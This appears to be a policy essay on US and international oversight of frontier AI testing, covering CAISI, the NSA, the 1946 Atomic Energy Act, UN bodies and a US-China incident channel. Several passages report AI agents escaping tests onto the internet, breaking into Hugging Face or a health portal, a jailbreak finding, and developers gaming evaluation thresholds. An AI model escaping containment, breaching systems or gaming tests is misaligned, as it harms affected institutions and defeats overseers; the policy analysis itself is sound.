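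Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025) saw a turn from public accountability and long-term risk towards speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, saw the same core mission continuing under a new name. Testing did go on much as before, as MacKenzie's view suggests, but the change in the list of risks supports Carvao. In 2024 President Joe Biden had included privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression among the subjects of testing, whereas the Department of Commerce told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Anyone who prefers a civilian evaluator because it considers a wider range of risks therefore needs Congress to write that range into law.

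CAISI evaluates models before and after release, and developers often give it versions with reduced or removed safeguards. A commercial model will normally refuse to write an attack on a hospital's network, and testers can't tell from the refusal whether the model could have written one. Without the safeguards, they can see what a user who bypassed them could do. Developers can use the findings to improve their products but are not required to.

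Experts from other agencies may take part in the tests and give CAISI regular feedback through TRAINS, the interagency taskforce it leads. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. A civilian body can therefore lead the work and arrange classified tests, which weakens the claim that secrecy requires a security agency to be in charge.

By early May 2026, when it announced agreements with three more developers, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their agreements, so all five major American developers were taking part, Tom's Hardware reported. The count of evaluations is CAISI's own, and one cannot tell from it how thorough they were or whether any developer delayed a release because of them.

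*CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) mentions that CAISI also has a project with the non-profit OpenMined on evaluating systems while keeping data confidential, which might reassure companies that worry about their secrets. CAISI also works on evaluation methods with the General Services Administration, which brings it a little closer to the people who buy for the federal government.

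### How Biden divided the testing

Biden had tried a version of the civilian lead in October 2024, by memorandum rather than by law. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), known as NSM-25, divided the work as follows.

| Kind of test | Who was responsible |
|---|---|
| Unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, for autonomous behaviour and, where appropriate, for risks to civil rights | AI Safety Institute |
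| Classified tests of a model's usefulness in cyber attacks | NSA, through its AI Security Center |
| Tests for nuclear and radiological risks | Energy Department, mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the nuclear arsenal |
| Classified tests for biological and chemical risks | Energy Department, Homeland Security and the AI Safety Institute, which first had to draw up a plan |
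| Suitability for an agency's own use | The agency that wanted to use the model |

Agencies had to share their results with the institute within 30 days of finishing a test, as far as classification rules allowed. If any agency concluded that a model could significantly harm public safety, the institute would inform the developer and pass on recommendations. The NSA would contribute knowledge that only it had, while a civilian body combined the agencies' results. In 2026 Trump reversed this relationship for cyber capabilities by giving the determination to the NSA director.

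Biden only partly separated the evaluator from the user. The institute was not responsible for judging systems that agencies might use for national security, so an intelligence agency that wanted to buy a model still judged the model itself. NSM-25 did set rules for such use. Full separation would require an outside evaluator for those systems too.

Biden's arrangement was also weaker than a statute could have made it. Developers took part voluntarily, and the institute's annual report went to the President and did not have to be published. Biden told the institute to try, within 180 days, to test at least two frontier models before their release. This target was modest because the institute already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, as FedScoop pointed out.

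### Money, power and independence

The most obvious objection to putting CAISI in the lead is that it is small. It has about $15 million for this year, according to Transformer, from its annual $10 million and a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years. Britain's institute has a much larger budget and more than three times the staff. It also appears to find more vulnerabilities. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several that the British institute found and none from CAISI, though developers write these documents and may not mention everything that CAISI told them.

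Supporters reply that Congress can easily increase CAISI's small budget, and that the center has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led model alignment work at OpenAI. But Congress has been slow to increase the budget, and a bill that a House committee considered in June would have raised it to only $20 million.

CAISI's lack of power is harder to fix. No company or department has to take its advice. It seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the export-control directive, but Transformer concluded that its work had little influence on the outcome, which depended on a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Britain's institute also lacks regulatory powers, yet it appears to have more influence in government. Its chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI, and a former chief AI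 officer at GCHQ became its interim director. A civilian evaluator's influence may therefore come partly from links with a security agency, which is a problem for anyone who wants to keep the two far apart.

Congress could give CAISI's findings legal weight without giving CAISI the power to ban anything, as the Atlantic Council proposes. But companies that fear enforcement may stop handing over their models. The Atlantic Council would address this by setting thresholds for review that do not depend on what companies volunteer. That helps, but CAISI still cannot examine a model it does not have, so the plan probably needs compulsory testing of the kind OpenAI suggested. Compulsory testing would require a much larger CAISI. Khan points out that under OpenAI's deadline, a model could go on sale simply because CAISI was too busy to finish testing it. She thinks the government could do the work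 itself while there are only about five frontier developers, perhaps faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors.

The civilian centre and the NSA both need developers to hand over unreleased models, so dependence on industry is not a reason to prefer the NSA. Still, a small centre that borrows its methods from developers is easier to influence than a large agency with its own methods.

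CAISI's place in the Commerce Department is a further difficulty. The department exists to promote economic growth, and it expects CAISI to protect American companies from foreign rules. A damning report on an American model could hurt sales and give foreign regulators an argument for regulating it. Some members of Congress have therefore considered moving CAISI to the Energy Department, the State Department or the Pentagon, according to Transformer. A move to the Pentagon would put the main evaluator under one of the government's biggest users of AI.

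In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the head of its science office, and to Cairncross, whose office had proposed the rival evaluation centre. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The move might bring CAISI more attention and money, as some people argued to Associated Press, but it would not make CAISI independent of the President. That would require Congress to protect CAISI's leaders by law.

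### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

Congress did something similar after the Second World War, when it took control of atomic energy away from the army, whose General Leslie Groves had run the project that built the bomb. In October 1945 President Harry Truman urged Congress to pass the May-Johnson bill, which the army had helped draft and which would have created a commission with sweeping powers. Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi found the bill acceptable, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, but many of the project's other scientists thought it would keep research under military control in peacetime. They particularly disliked the penalties for security breaches, ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine.

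Truman withdrew his support as opposition grew, and in December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill. McMahon originally planned to give the military no control over the new commission, according to the Nuclear Museum. Groves objected to this, to the bill's security provisions and to civilian custody of the weapons. He persuaded Senator Arthur Vandenberg to propose a military liaison board, and Truman signed the amended bill on 1 August 1946.

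The U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) gave control of atomic energy to a full-time civilian commission of five. The Senate had to confirm the members, who served staggered five-year terms after a transitional period. The President could remove them for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Before licensing a commercial use of atomic energy, the commission had to report on its social, political, economic and international effects. The President then sent the report to Congress, and the commission could not issue the license until Congress had been in session for ninety days.

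The armed forces kept strong influence over the commission. It had to consult a Military Liaison Committee on any matter the committee considered military, and keep it fully informed. If the committee objected to a decision, the Secretary of War or the Secretary of the Navy could take the matter to the President, who made the final decision. A serving or retired officer ran the commission's division for military applications. Congress could adapt this to AI by having a civilian body make the first decision, while letting the NSA see every evaluation, object in writing and appeal to the President.

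Atomic research remained secret under civilian control. Congress restricted all data on making atomic weapons, whoever produced them, unless the commission judged them safe to publish. Disclosure was punishable by up to twenty years in prison, or by death if the offender meant to injure the United States and a jury recommended it. These sentences were longer than the ones scientists had protested against in the army-backed bill. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* attributes the heavy punishments to last-minute changes. A law that gave CAISI the lead could likewise keep most of its findings secret unless Congress required publication.

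The Act also left open who would hold the bombs, because it let the President direct the commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces. Truman left almost the whole stockpile with the commission, but from Dwight Eisenhower's presidency onwards the military held nearly every weapon, even though Congress had not substantially changed that part of the law. If Congress gave CAISI the lead in testing but let the President reassign the work, the work could pass to the NSA in the same way.

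The commission's later history supports the complaint about the Commerce Department. In 1954 Congress told the commission to promote a private nuclear industry, protect the public from that industry's hazards, and keep making weapons. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the safety work, describes these roles as in many respects inseparable and incompatible. Critics in the 1960s accused the older commission of lax rules on radiation and reactor safety. According to another NRC history, by 1974 even supporters of nuclear power agreed that promotion and regulation belonged in different agencies. Congress abolished the older commission that year.

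The comparison with AI fails mainly because the government already owned atomic technology in 1946, whereas private companies own today's frontier models. Congress made the Atomic Energy Commission the owner of all fissionable material and nearly all the plants that could produce it, and told the President to transfer the army's atomic weapons and facilities to it. CAISI would still have to ask companies for each model if a law only named it lead evaluator without also giving it a right of access. The commission could also recall fissionable material from a user who ignored its safety standards, but no agency can recall a model's weights once they are published. Because the commission made bombs as well as controlling them, its history is a precedent for civilian control but not for separating a technology's evaluator from its user.

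## The case for international oversight

The American dispute is over which US body should control advanced AI. Supporters of international oversight argue that no country's security agencies should decide alone, because people in other countries also live with the results. In July 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments not to delay agreeing on common rules. The further AI advances without them, he said, "the less say governments and people will have in the outcome" (United Nations, 2026). China's foreign ministry also wants the UN to have the central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. This position serves China's interests, since China trails the United States in AI but has an equal vote in the General Assembly.

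The first argument for international oversight is that AI can cause damage across borders. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Under Executive Order 14409, Australian officials have no say in which models the NSA examines.

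Supporters also distrust national agencies because those agencies compete with rivals. An official may approve a system despite seeing that it is dangerous, because they expect a rival to build one. Jay Clayton's fear of not being first is also present in China. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* cites Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, who said that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its adversaries.

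Shared verification is meant to make restraint safe. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two countries would each gain 1 unit of security if both held back a dangerous system, and that either would lose 4 units if it held back while the other secretly went ahead. Compared with carrying on as before, restraint is worthwhile only if the chance of deception is below one in five, where the expected gain (0.8 × 1) equals the expected loss (0.2 × 4). Inspectors therefore only have to make undetected cheating unlikely enough for each side to take the risk, even if they don't catch every cheat.

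### What allies learned from the June shutdown

The export-control directive of June 2026 showed allies of the United States that their access to American AI depends on Washington. British and American officials had both reviewed Anthropic's Fable 5 before its release, according to Elly Rostoum of CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy. British customers still lost access to it along with everyone else. Rostoum concludes that Washington can now use access to American AI as a tool of foreign policy, "without meaningful recourse" for the allies who rely on it.

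Allied leaders were more guarded. Several met Trump and company heads, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, at the G7 summit in Évian that month. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, they did not discuss the directive, and the meeting produced little beyond remarks on collaboration and regulation.

European plans are better evidence of how seriously governments take the problem. The European Commission announced a Technological Sovereignty Package, which includes a proposed law to expand Europe's computing infrastructure. In Britain, a group of companies including BAE Systems and Thales UK said they would design the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". RUSI expects the shutdown to strengthen this push, but the shutdown almost certainly did not start it, since plans of this size take more than a few weeks to prepare.

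Sovereign models would reduce dependence on Washington but would not create international oversight. In Britain, they would only give the security agencies a domestic model to make decisions about. Countries that can't afford their own may turn to open-weight models, many of them Chinese. Singapore's national programme already builds on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and no government could cut Singapore off from a copy it already holds.

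### Four jobs for an international body

People who call for international oversight of AI may mean any of four things: scientific assessment, a common standard, inspection or a binding limit. For the model in the opening example, which finds and exploits software flaws, scientific assessment would mean that scientists report to every government on what such models can do. A common standard would set how to measure those abilities, so that a score from London meant the same in Tokyo. Outside inspectors would check that the developer had run the tests and restricted the model as promised. A binding limit would forbid the model's release if it scored above a certain level.

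| Body | Job | What it can do | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | Assessment | Publish reports | First report published in July |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Discussion of standards | Bring governments, companies and researchers together | Next session in May 2027 |
| Network of national AI institutes | Standards for testing | Run joint tests by agreement | No power over developers |
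| REAIM summits on military AI | Standards for military use | Issue declarations that states may endorse | United States and China declined to endorse the latest |
| UN General Assembly | Calls for limits | Pass recommendations by majority | 163 to 5 for negotiations on autonomous weapons |
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | Binding limits | Adopt treaty rules if no member objects | Work on a possible accord by 2028 |
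| UN Security Council | Binding limits | Give orders to all UN members, unless one of five states vetoes them | Briefing on AI in September |
| US-China channel | Warnings of incidents | Pass messages between two governments | Agreed in September, with no published procedure |

None of these bodies inspects frontier models.

### Assessment and standards

The General Assembly created the scientific panel and the dialogue in one resolution, which Fudan University identifies as A/RES/79/325. The panel gathers scattered research into a factual baseline, and the dialogue gives all 193 member states a place to discuss it. According to the United Nations, the panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity, independent of any government or company. Their preliminary report covers seven domains, from the science of AI to its effects on security and human rights. According to IISD's summary, they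 found that safeguards are not keeping pace with AI's growing capabilities.

The co-chairs, computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and journalist Maria Ressa, called the report a common baseline for all governments, including those of countries where nobody builds frontier models, according to Mila, the research institute Bengio founded. A health ministry in a small country can use the report to judge a developer's claims without hiring its own testers. But the panel relies mostly on evidence that others choose to publish. It can't compel Anthropic to hand over a model or the NSA to disclose a score, so it has the least information about the capabilities that most concern governments.

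The United States opposed even this modest body. When the General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 states voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

Governments discussed the report at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Guterres told them that people were deploying AI faster than anyone, including its builders, could keep up with, according to the ITU, the UN telecommunications agency that helps run the dialogue's secretariat. The second session will take place in New York (United Nations, 2026). The dialogue can recommend standards, but states don't have to follow them.

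A smaller group has made more progress on testing methods. Nine countries and the European Union launched a network of national AI institutes in San Francisco in November 2024, and its members have since run joint tests to see whether they get the same results from the same model. CAISI and its British counterpart are members, but China is not. The network can therefore help allies bring their methods closer together, but it can't give the United States or China information about what the other's models can do.

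The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) to draw up principles for armed forces. About 60 countries endorsed the document from the 2024 summit in Seoul, including the United States but not China. At the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the declaration, and the United States and China both declined. The declaration was not binding, so fear of legal obligations evidently does not fully explain their refusal.

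### The vote and the veto on autonomous weapons

Talks on a binding limit have advanced furthest for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without direct human control. In October 2026, 163 states in the UN General Assembly voted for negotiations on rules for such weapons. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026).

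The result was different when the decision needed consensus. The 128 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms, met in Geneva from 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a rulebook. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reported that on 21 November, after overnight talks, members agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without saying whether it would be binding.

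Russia's procedural objections slowed the UN talks on autonomous weapons and forced the cancellation of several formal sessions, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). It also lists Russia, the United States and Israel as opponents of binding commitments. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) reports that more than 100 states wanted a treaty, and that Ukraine, which is fighting a war with drones, was among the countries that supported or would accept a protocol.

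The Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called the two-year mandate a "concrete result" that would help decide which weapons to ban and which to regulate. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". It does give members a task and a deadline, but they had already been discussing these weapons for 13 years, and the same states can still block the text in 2028.

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could give up on consensus and negotiate their own, as governments that wanted to ban anti-personnel mines did in the 1990s. The United States, Russia and China never joined the mine ban convention. A treaty on autonomous weapons would bind its members and might shame other countries, but those whose armies are most likely to use the weapons would probably not join.

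### The sovereignty objection

Trump told other Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA. There is a serious democratic argument for his objection. American voters can remove a President who restricts AI badly or fails to restrict it, but not an international official. In the General Assembly, North Korea's vote counts as much as India's. A majority made up mostly of states that build no frontier models could restrict companies in the few that do, while losing little themselves. And a government that trusted its defence to an international body would be unable to recover if that body made a mistake or a rival gained control of it.

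Supporters can answer that governments use their sovereignty when they sign treaties, and can usually withdraw. The United States already accepts intrusive inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which it ratified in 1997. International inspectors visit American chemical plants, including private ones. National control also has an accountability problem, because a French hospital that lost access to Fable 5 in June couldn't vote against the American Commerce Secretary.

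The objection is therefore strong against binding rules made by majority vote, but weak against a scientific panel with no power to give orders. The United States opposed even that panel. Consensus protects sovereignty better, but it does so by giving every government a veto, as the Geneva talks showed.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Trump has been more willing to deal with China directly. The two countries held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results as modest. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because the US sent technical experts while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. No official AI talks followed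 for over two years, although Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to resume them (Xiao 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*).

The first new session took place in September as part of trade talks, according to China's Commerce Ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel to warn each other of AI incidents. The two governments published almost the same text but gave the dialogue different names. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". China's version, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) presents alongside the American one, calls it an "AI Dialogue". The White House had said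 that both leaders agreed to use Trump's term.

A working channel between the United States and China needs staff and procedures as well as a written agreement. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and shuts down a hospital in Shanghai. The company would have to notice and tell the U.S. government. An American official would then have to decide whether the incident was serious enough to report to China, and someone in Beijing would have to take the call and know what to do. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries first need domestic systems that require companies to report serious incidents, then an agreed threshold and dedicated technical staff.

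In mid-November the American task force was still working on national reporting standards. Public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that unless agencies can evaluate models and define thresholds, leaders will get "a channel rather than a process". Washington's dispute over who runs testing therefore also matters abroad. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in ThePrint, says Chinese officials have wondered whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough.

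Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has spoken for the American side, also wanted the dialogue to cover best practice in testing models and keeping human judgement in control, Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed on human involvement in military AI, but The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quoted him describing the agreement in two ways. One was that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the other was that no "major military operation" should start without a person. A drone that picks its own target during a battle a general has already ordered would violate the first version but not the second.

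VOA did not find the agreement in any written statement from the talks. The Chinese account promised greater cooperation on AI, and the United States had not yet published its own, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. For now, the agreement is known only from what Bessent has said, and nobody can check compliance because its terms are unknown.

### How nuclear inspectors count

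Supporters of stronger oversight often want an equivalent for AI of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The United States proposed a more ambitious body in June 1946, while Congress was still debating who should control atomic energy at home. Under the plan, which Bernard Baruch presented to the UN, an international authority would own or manage dangerous atomic activities everywhere. The Soviet Union refused to accept inspection while the United States still had its bombs. The IAEA, founded in 1957, had a much narrower role than the authority Baruch proposed.

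Its inspectors work like accountants. A state declares its nuclear material and where it keeps it, and the inspectors compare the records with what they measure:

*material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock*

Suppose a store starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships out 15, so it should end with 105. If inspectors measure 104.7, the gap of 0.3 kilograms may be a measurement error. If they measure 96, 9 kilograms are missing, and the IAEA treats 8 as roughly enough for a bomb. For highly enriched uranium, the figure is 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved material between visits.

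This method can't find what a state never declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme. The IAEA then drew up an optional additional agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared places and take samples from surfaces and soil.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can't punish anyone. In 1992 their samples suggested that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it admitted. The IAEA can report such cases to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a response. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear bomb four years later.

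### Chips, models and the verification objection

Advanced AI chips are the best candidate for similar accounting. Only a few companies can make them, and each chip can carry a serial number. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of them in buildings that use as much electricity as a town, so an undeclared data centre of that size would be hard to hide.

But an inspector learns much less from counting chips than from weighing plutonium. If a data centre has 100,000 chips in January and still has them all in June, the operator may have trained a forbidden model in March. The inspector needs records of what the chips were used for, and those records could also expose a company's methods or an army's plans. A country may also use chips located abroad. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data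 centres abroad, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

A trained model is even harder to track. Its weights are a file, and a thief who copies the file leaves the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing. Better training methods also keep reducing the computing power needed for a given capability, so an inspector's computing threshold could be out of date within a year or two, whereas physics keeps the amount of plutonium in a bomb fairly stable.

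The political bargain would also differ from the nuclear one. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most states promised not to build bombs and accepted inspection in return for help with civilian nuclear technology. The five recognised nuclear powers kept their weapons and chose which civilian sites to open to inspectors. An AI inspectorate would have to begin with the United States and China, which have the most to hide. Other countries might accept limits in return for reliable access to frontier models, but the June shutdown made it harder for Washington to persuade them that access would be reliable.

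The strongest form of the verification objection is that an AI treaty would restrain only honest governments. A state could sign, open its declared data centres to inspectors, and still run a copied model on a secret military network. Autonomous weapons raise the same difficulty, because a software update after an inspection can remove a drone's requirement for human approval.

Supporters' partial answer is that some useful agreements need little trust. A participant in the unofficial talks between Brookings and Tsinghua University said that American and Chinese experts meet in a context "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest", according to Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026). If an AI agent shuts down a hospital, the hospital's country will notice, so a government that failed to send a warning would risk discovery. Checks on large data centres could also make a secret training run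 slower and more expensive, bringing the risk of deception closer to a level that each side could accept.

That answer works for incident warnings, and perhaps for limits on the largest training runs, but not for a ban on using an existing model, since a few ordinary servers can run a copy. Even the easier agreements may take time. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most that relations between the two countries now allow.

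## Whether model tests have to be secret

Supporters of the security agencies, of a civilian lead and of international oversight disagree first about how much outsiders may learn from a test. The NSA's benchmark is classified, CAISI used to publish its findings, and the UN's scientific panel can assess only what somebody else makes public. A test produces several kinds of information, and a government can publish some of them and keep the rest secret, though people on every side tend to talk about "the test" as if it were one secret.

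### What a test contains

| Information | What an adversary gains if it is public | What the public loses if it is secret |
|---|---|---|
| Test items (the tasks and their answers) | A list of the attacks that testers look for | Outside checks on whether the tasks are realistic |
| Exploits found | A working attack, until somebody repairs the software | A warning, and a reason to install the repair |
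| Threshold | A rough idea of how much skill worries the government | Any way to see whether every company faces the same standard |
| Procedure (tools, attempts, computing budget, deadlines) | Very little | The means to interpret a score |
| Overall result | A guide to which model is worth stealing | Notice of what attackers may soon be able to do |
| Reasons for a decision | Possibly a hint about an open weakness | The ability to contest the decision |

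Even without the threat of spies, testers have a reason to hide the tasks, because a developer that can read the answers may train a model on them, even by accident. The score then measures what the model has memorized. A model might also look up the answers itself. Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies the Chinese Communist Party, cites a third-party test in which the Chinese model Kimi K3 escaped onto the open internet, where it could have found any published solutions.

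Tests can still reveal large differences between models even when anyone can read the tasks. ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, consists of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the leading models gained the ability to run arbitrary code in 20 of the 41 tasks on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

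Publishing an exploit is dangerous until the flaw is repaired. Once the maker has issued a repair, attackers can often find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions, so continued secrecy mostly hurts people who have not installed the repair. Rushing repairs can also do harm. According to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, repairs for flaws found by AI caused outages at banks, airlines and federal agencies. Testers should therefore allow time for checking a repair as well as writing it.

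Whether the threshold should be secret is a harder question. A developer who knew the exact threshold could aim just below it, a concern that applies more to American companies than to foreign spies. But if only the NSA knows the threshold, outsiders cannot tell whether the agency treats rival developers alike. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the agency's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake.

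Publishing a test's procedure would give a hostile intelligence service almost nothing, and readers can't understand a score without it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) normally limits a model to 2.5 million tokens per task, a token being a fragment of text that the model reads or writes. On its simulated networks it allows up to 100 million, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says the staff expected results to keep improving beyond that. The same model can look weak or formidable depending on the token limit. Procedure also includes the government's own deadlines, which would hardly help anyone break into a network if they were published. De Mooy complains that nobody has defined when the 30-day review under Executive Order 14409 starts, what justifies an extension or what happens when time runs out.

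Thieves may care about the overall result, but they can often learn as much from the safety documents that developers publish. The reasons for a decision, in the last row of the table, matter most to companies and their customers. When the Commerce Department issued its export-control directive in June, it cited an undisclosed security concern. Five Democrats in the U.S. Senate (2026) wrote in August that the concern was "later described as a narrow jailbreak finding". A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards. The department could have disclosed that there was a jailbreak without helping criminals, as long as it kept the prompt secret. Customers who had lost the model could have used that information to judge whether other models were likely to have the same problem.

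The senators argue that unexplained restrictions lead customers to avoid relying on American models and turn to Chinese ones. As evidence, they mention that a Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the directive. The argument is plausible, but this is weak evidence for it because share prices move for many reasons. The Atlantic Council also warns American developers that the government can suspend their main products under criteria the public has never seen.

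### A model just below the threshold

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the NSA's benchmark has 100 tasks and that a model needs 60 successes to count as a covered frontier model. A developer submits a model that manages 58. With only 100 tasks, luck affects the score a good deal. The usual 95 per cent margin of error is

*1.96 × √(0.58 × 0.42 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.10*

or about ten percentage points either way. If the model's true success rate is 58 per cent, it would still reach 60 on a fresh set of equally hard tasks almost four times in ten. The NSA nevertheless has to decide one way or the other. It concludes that the model is not covered, and the developer puts it on general sale.

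If the NSA says nothing, a hospital's security officer has no reason to think about this model. Suppose instead that the agency publishes a short statement saying that the model finished just below the threshold, that the benchmark has 100 tasks and a margin of about ten points, and that each task had a budget of a stated size. The security officer learns that "not covered" does not mean harmless, and can replace an old server before the model goes on sale. A competitor whose model scored 61 can ask why two nearly identical models got different treatment. A foreign intelligence officer learns nothing about the tasks, only that a fairly capable model exists, which the developer's advertising would have revealed anyway.

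There is a case for publishing "just below" instead of 58. A developer that saw an exact score for each version it submitted could work out which changes lower the score without making the model less dangerous, and stop once the score reached 59.

During the test, the model also discovers a flaw in backup software that hospitals use. The NSA should tell the software's maker and keep the flaw secret until a fix is ready. If the agency classifies the whole test because of the flaw, hospitals won't be warned about the model, even though that warning need not mention the backup software.

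### The halt to CAISI's reports

CAISI used to publish evaluations, including two of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that came out in September 2025 and on 1 May 2026. The office of Senator Budd, a Republican who supports the NSA's role, credited CAISI's DeepSeek research with helping American businesses avoid unsafe systems.

In April 2026, the White House removed the director, AI researcher Collin Burns, after four days, and Chris Fall replaced him. Some unnamed officials felt that the removal stemmed from the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times. As far as is publicly known, no law protected the director's job, so his removal was not a bypass.

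At about the same time, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, to help manage CAISI, according to an unnamed senior Commerce official whose account CNA relayed in October. If this account is accurate, Lutnick himself brought the White House into CAISI's management, so the White House did not simply seize control of CAISI from the Commerce Department.

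In May, CAISI took down its announcement of agreements with three more developers. According to unnamed sources, the White House had told it to. The agreements apparently stayed in effect, and a government breaks no rule by withdrawing an announcement.

In June, about a week after Trump signed the order, Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies put the order into effect, according to the Journal's unnamed sources. CAISI kept testing models internally. Some officials saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over testing, which would mean the motive was control rather than security. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston said that many agencies were working closely together on Trump's AI agenda and that Cairncross was doing excellent work to protect Americans while promoting innovation. In the remarks the Journal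 quoted, she did not identify any harm a CAISI report had done.

CAISI enforces no rules and had no clear duty to publish, so the halt is best described as a change of policy that left the public with a weaker check. The administration's 2025 AI Action Plan told CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, but only "as appropriate". Of the four kinds of bypass, the halt most resembles disabling an overseer, because testers who can't publish can't warn anyone outside the government.

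The secrecy was also less complete than the early reports suggested. On 17 July CAISI (2026) released findings on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The full 21-page document, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), compares it with two American models, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, both several months old by then. Six days later CAISI and AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, which did not name the American models used for comparison. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives their average score as 76.2 per cent, against 32.2 for Kimi K3.

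Neither agency's security interests clearly explain this pattern. CAISI reported publicly that GLM-5.2's safeguards permit help with developing exploits, and that anyone who runs a copy can bypass them anyway. A criminal could use that information to choose a free model. The scores of closed American models are less useful to a criminal, because the developers decide who gets access and what the public versions refuse to do. The government published the riskier finding, presumably because defenders need it too, but left the American models unnamed in the less risky one. The companies may have asked for anonymity, or CAISI may have wanted to avoid ranking American products.

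Khanna also wrote that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, even though the Action Plan had called for them. An adversary would gain little from those results, since anyone can ask the models about Tiananmen Square.

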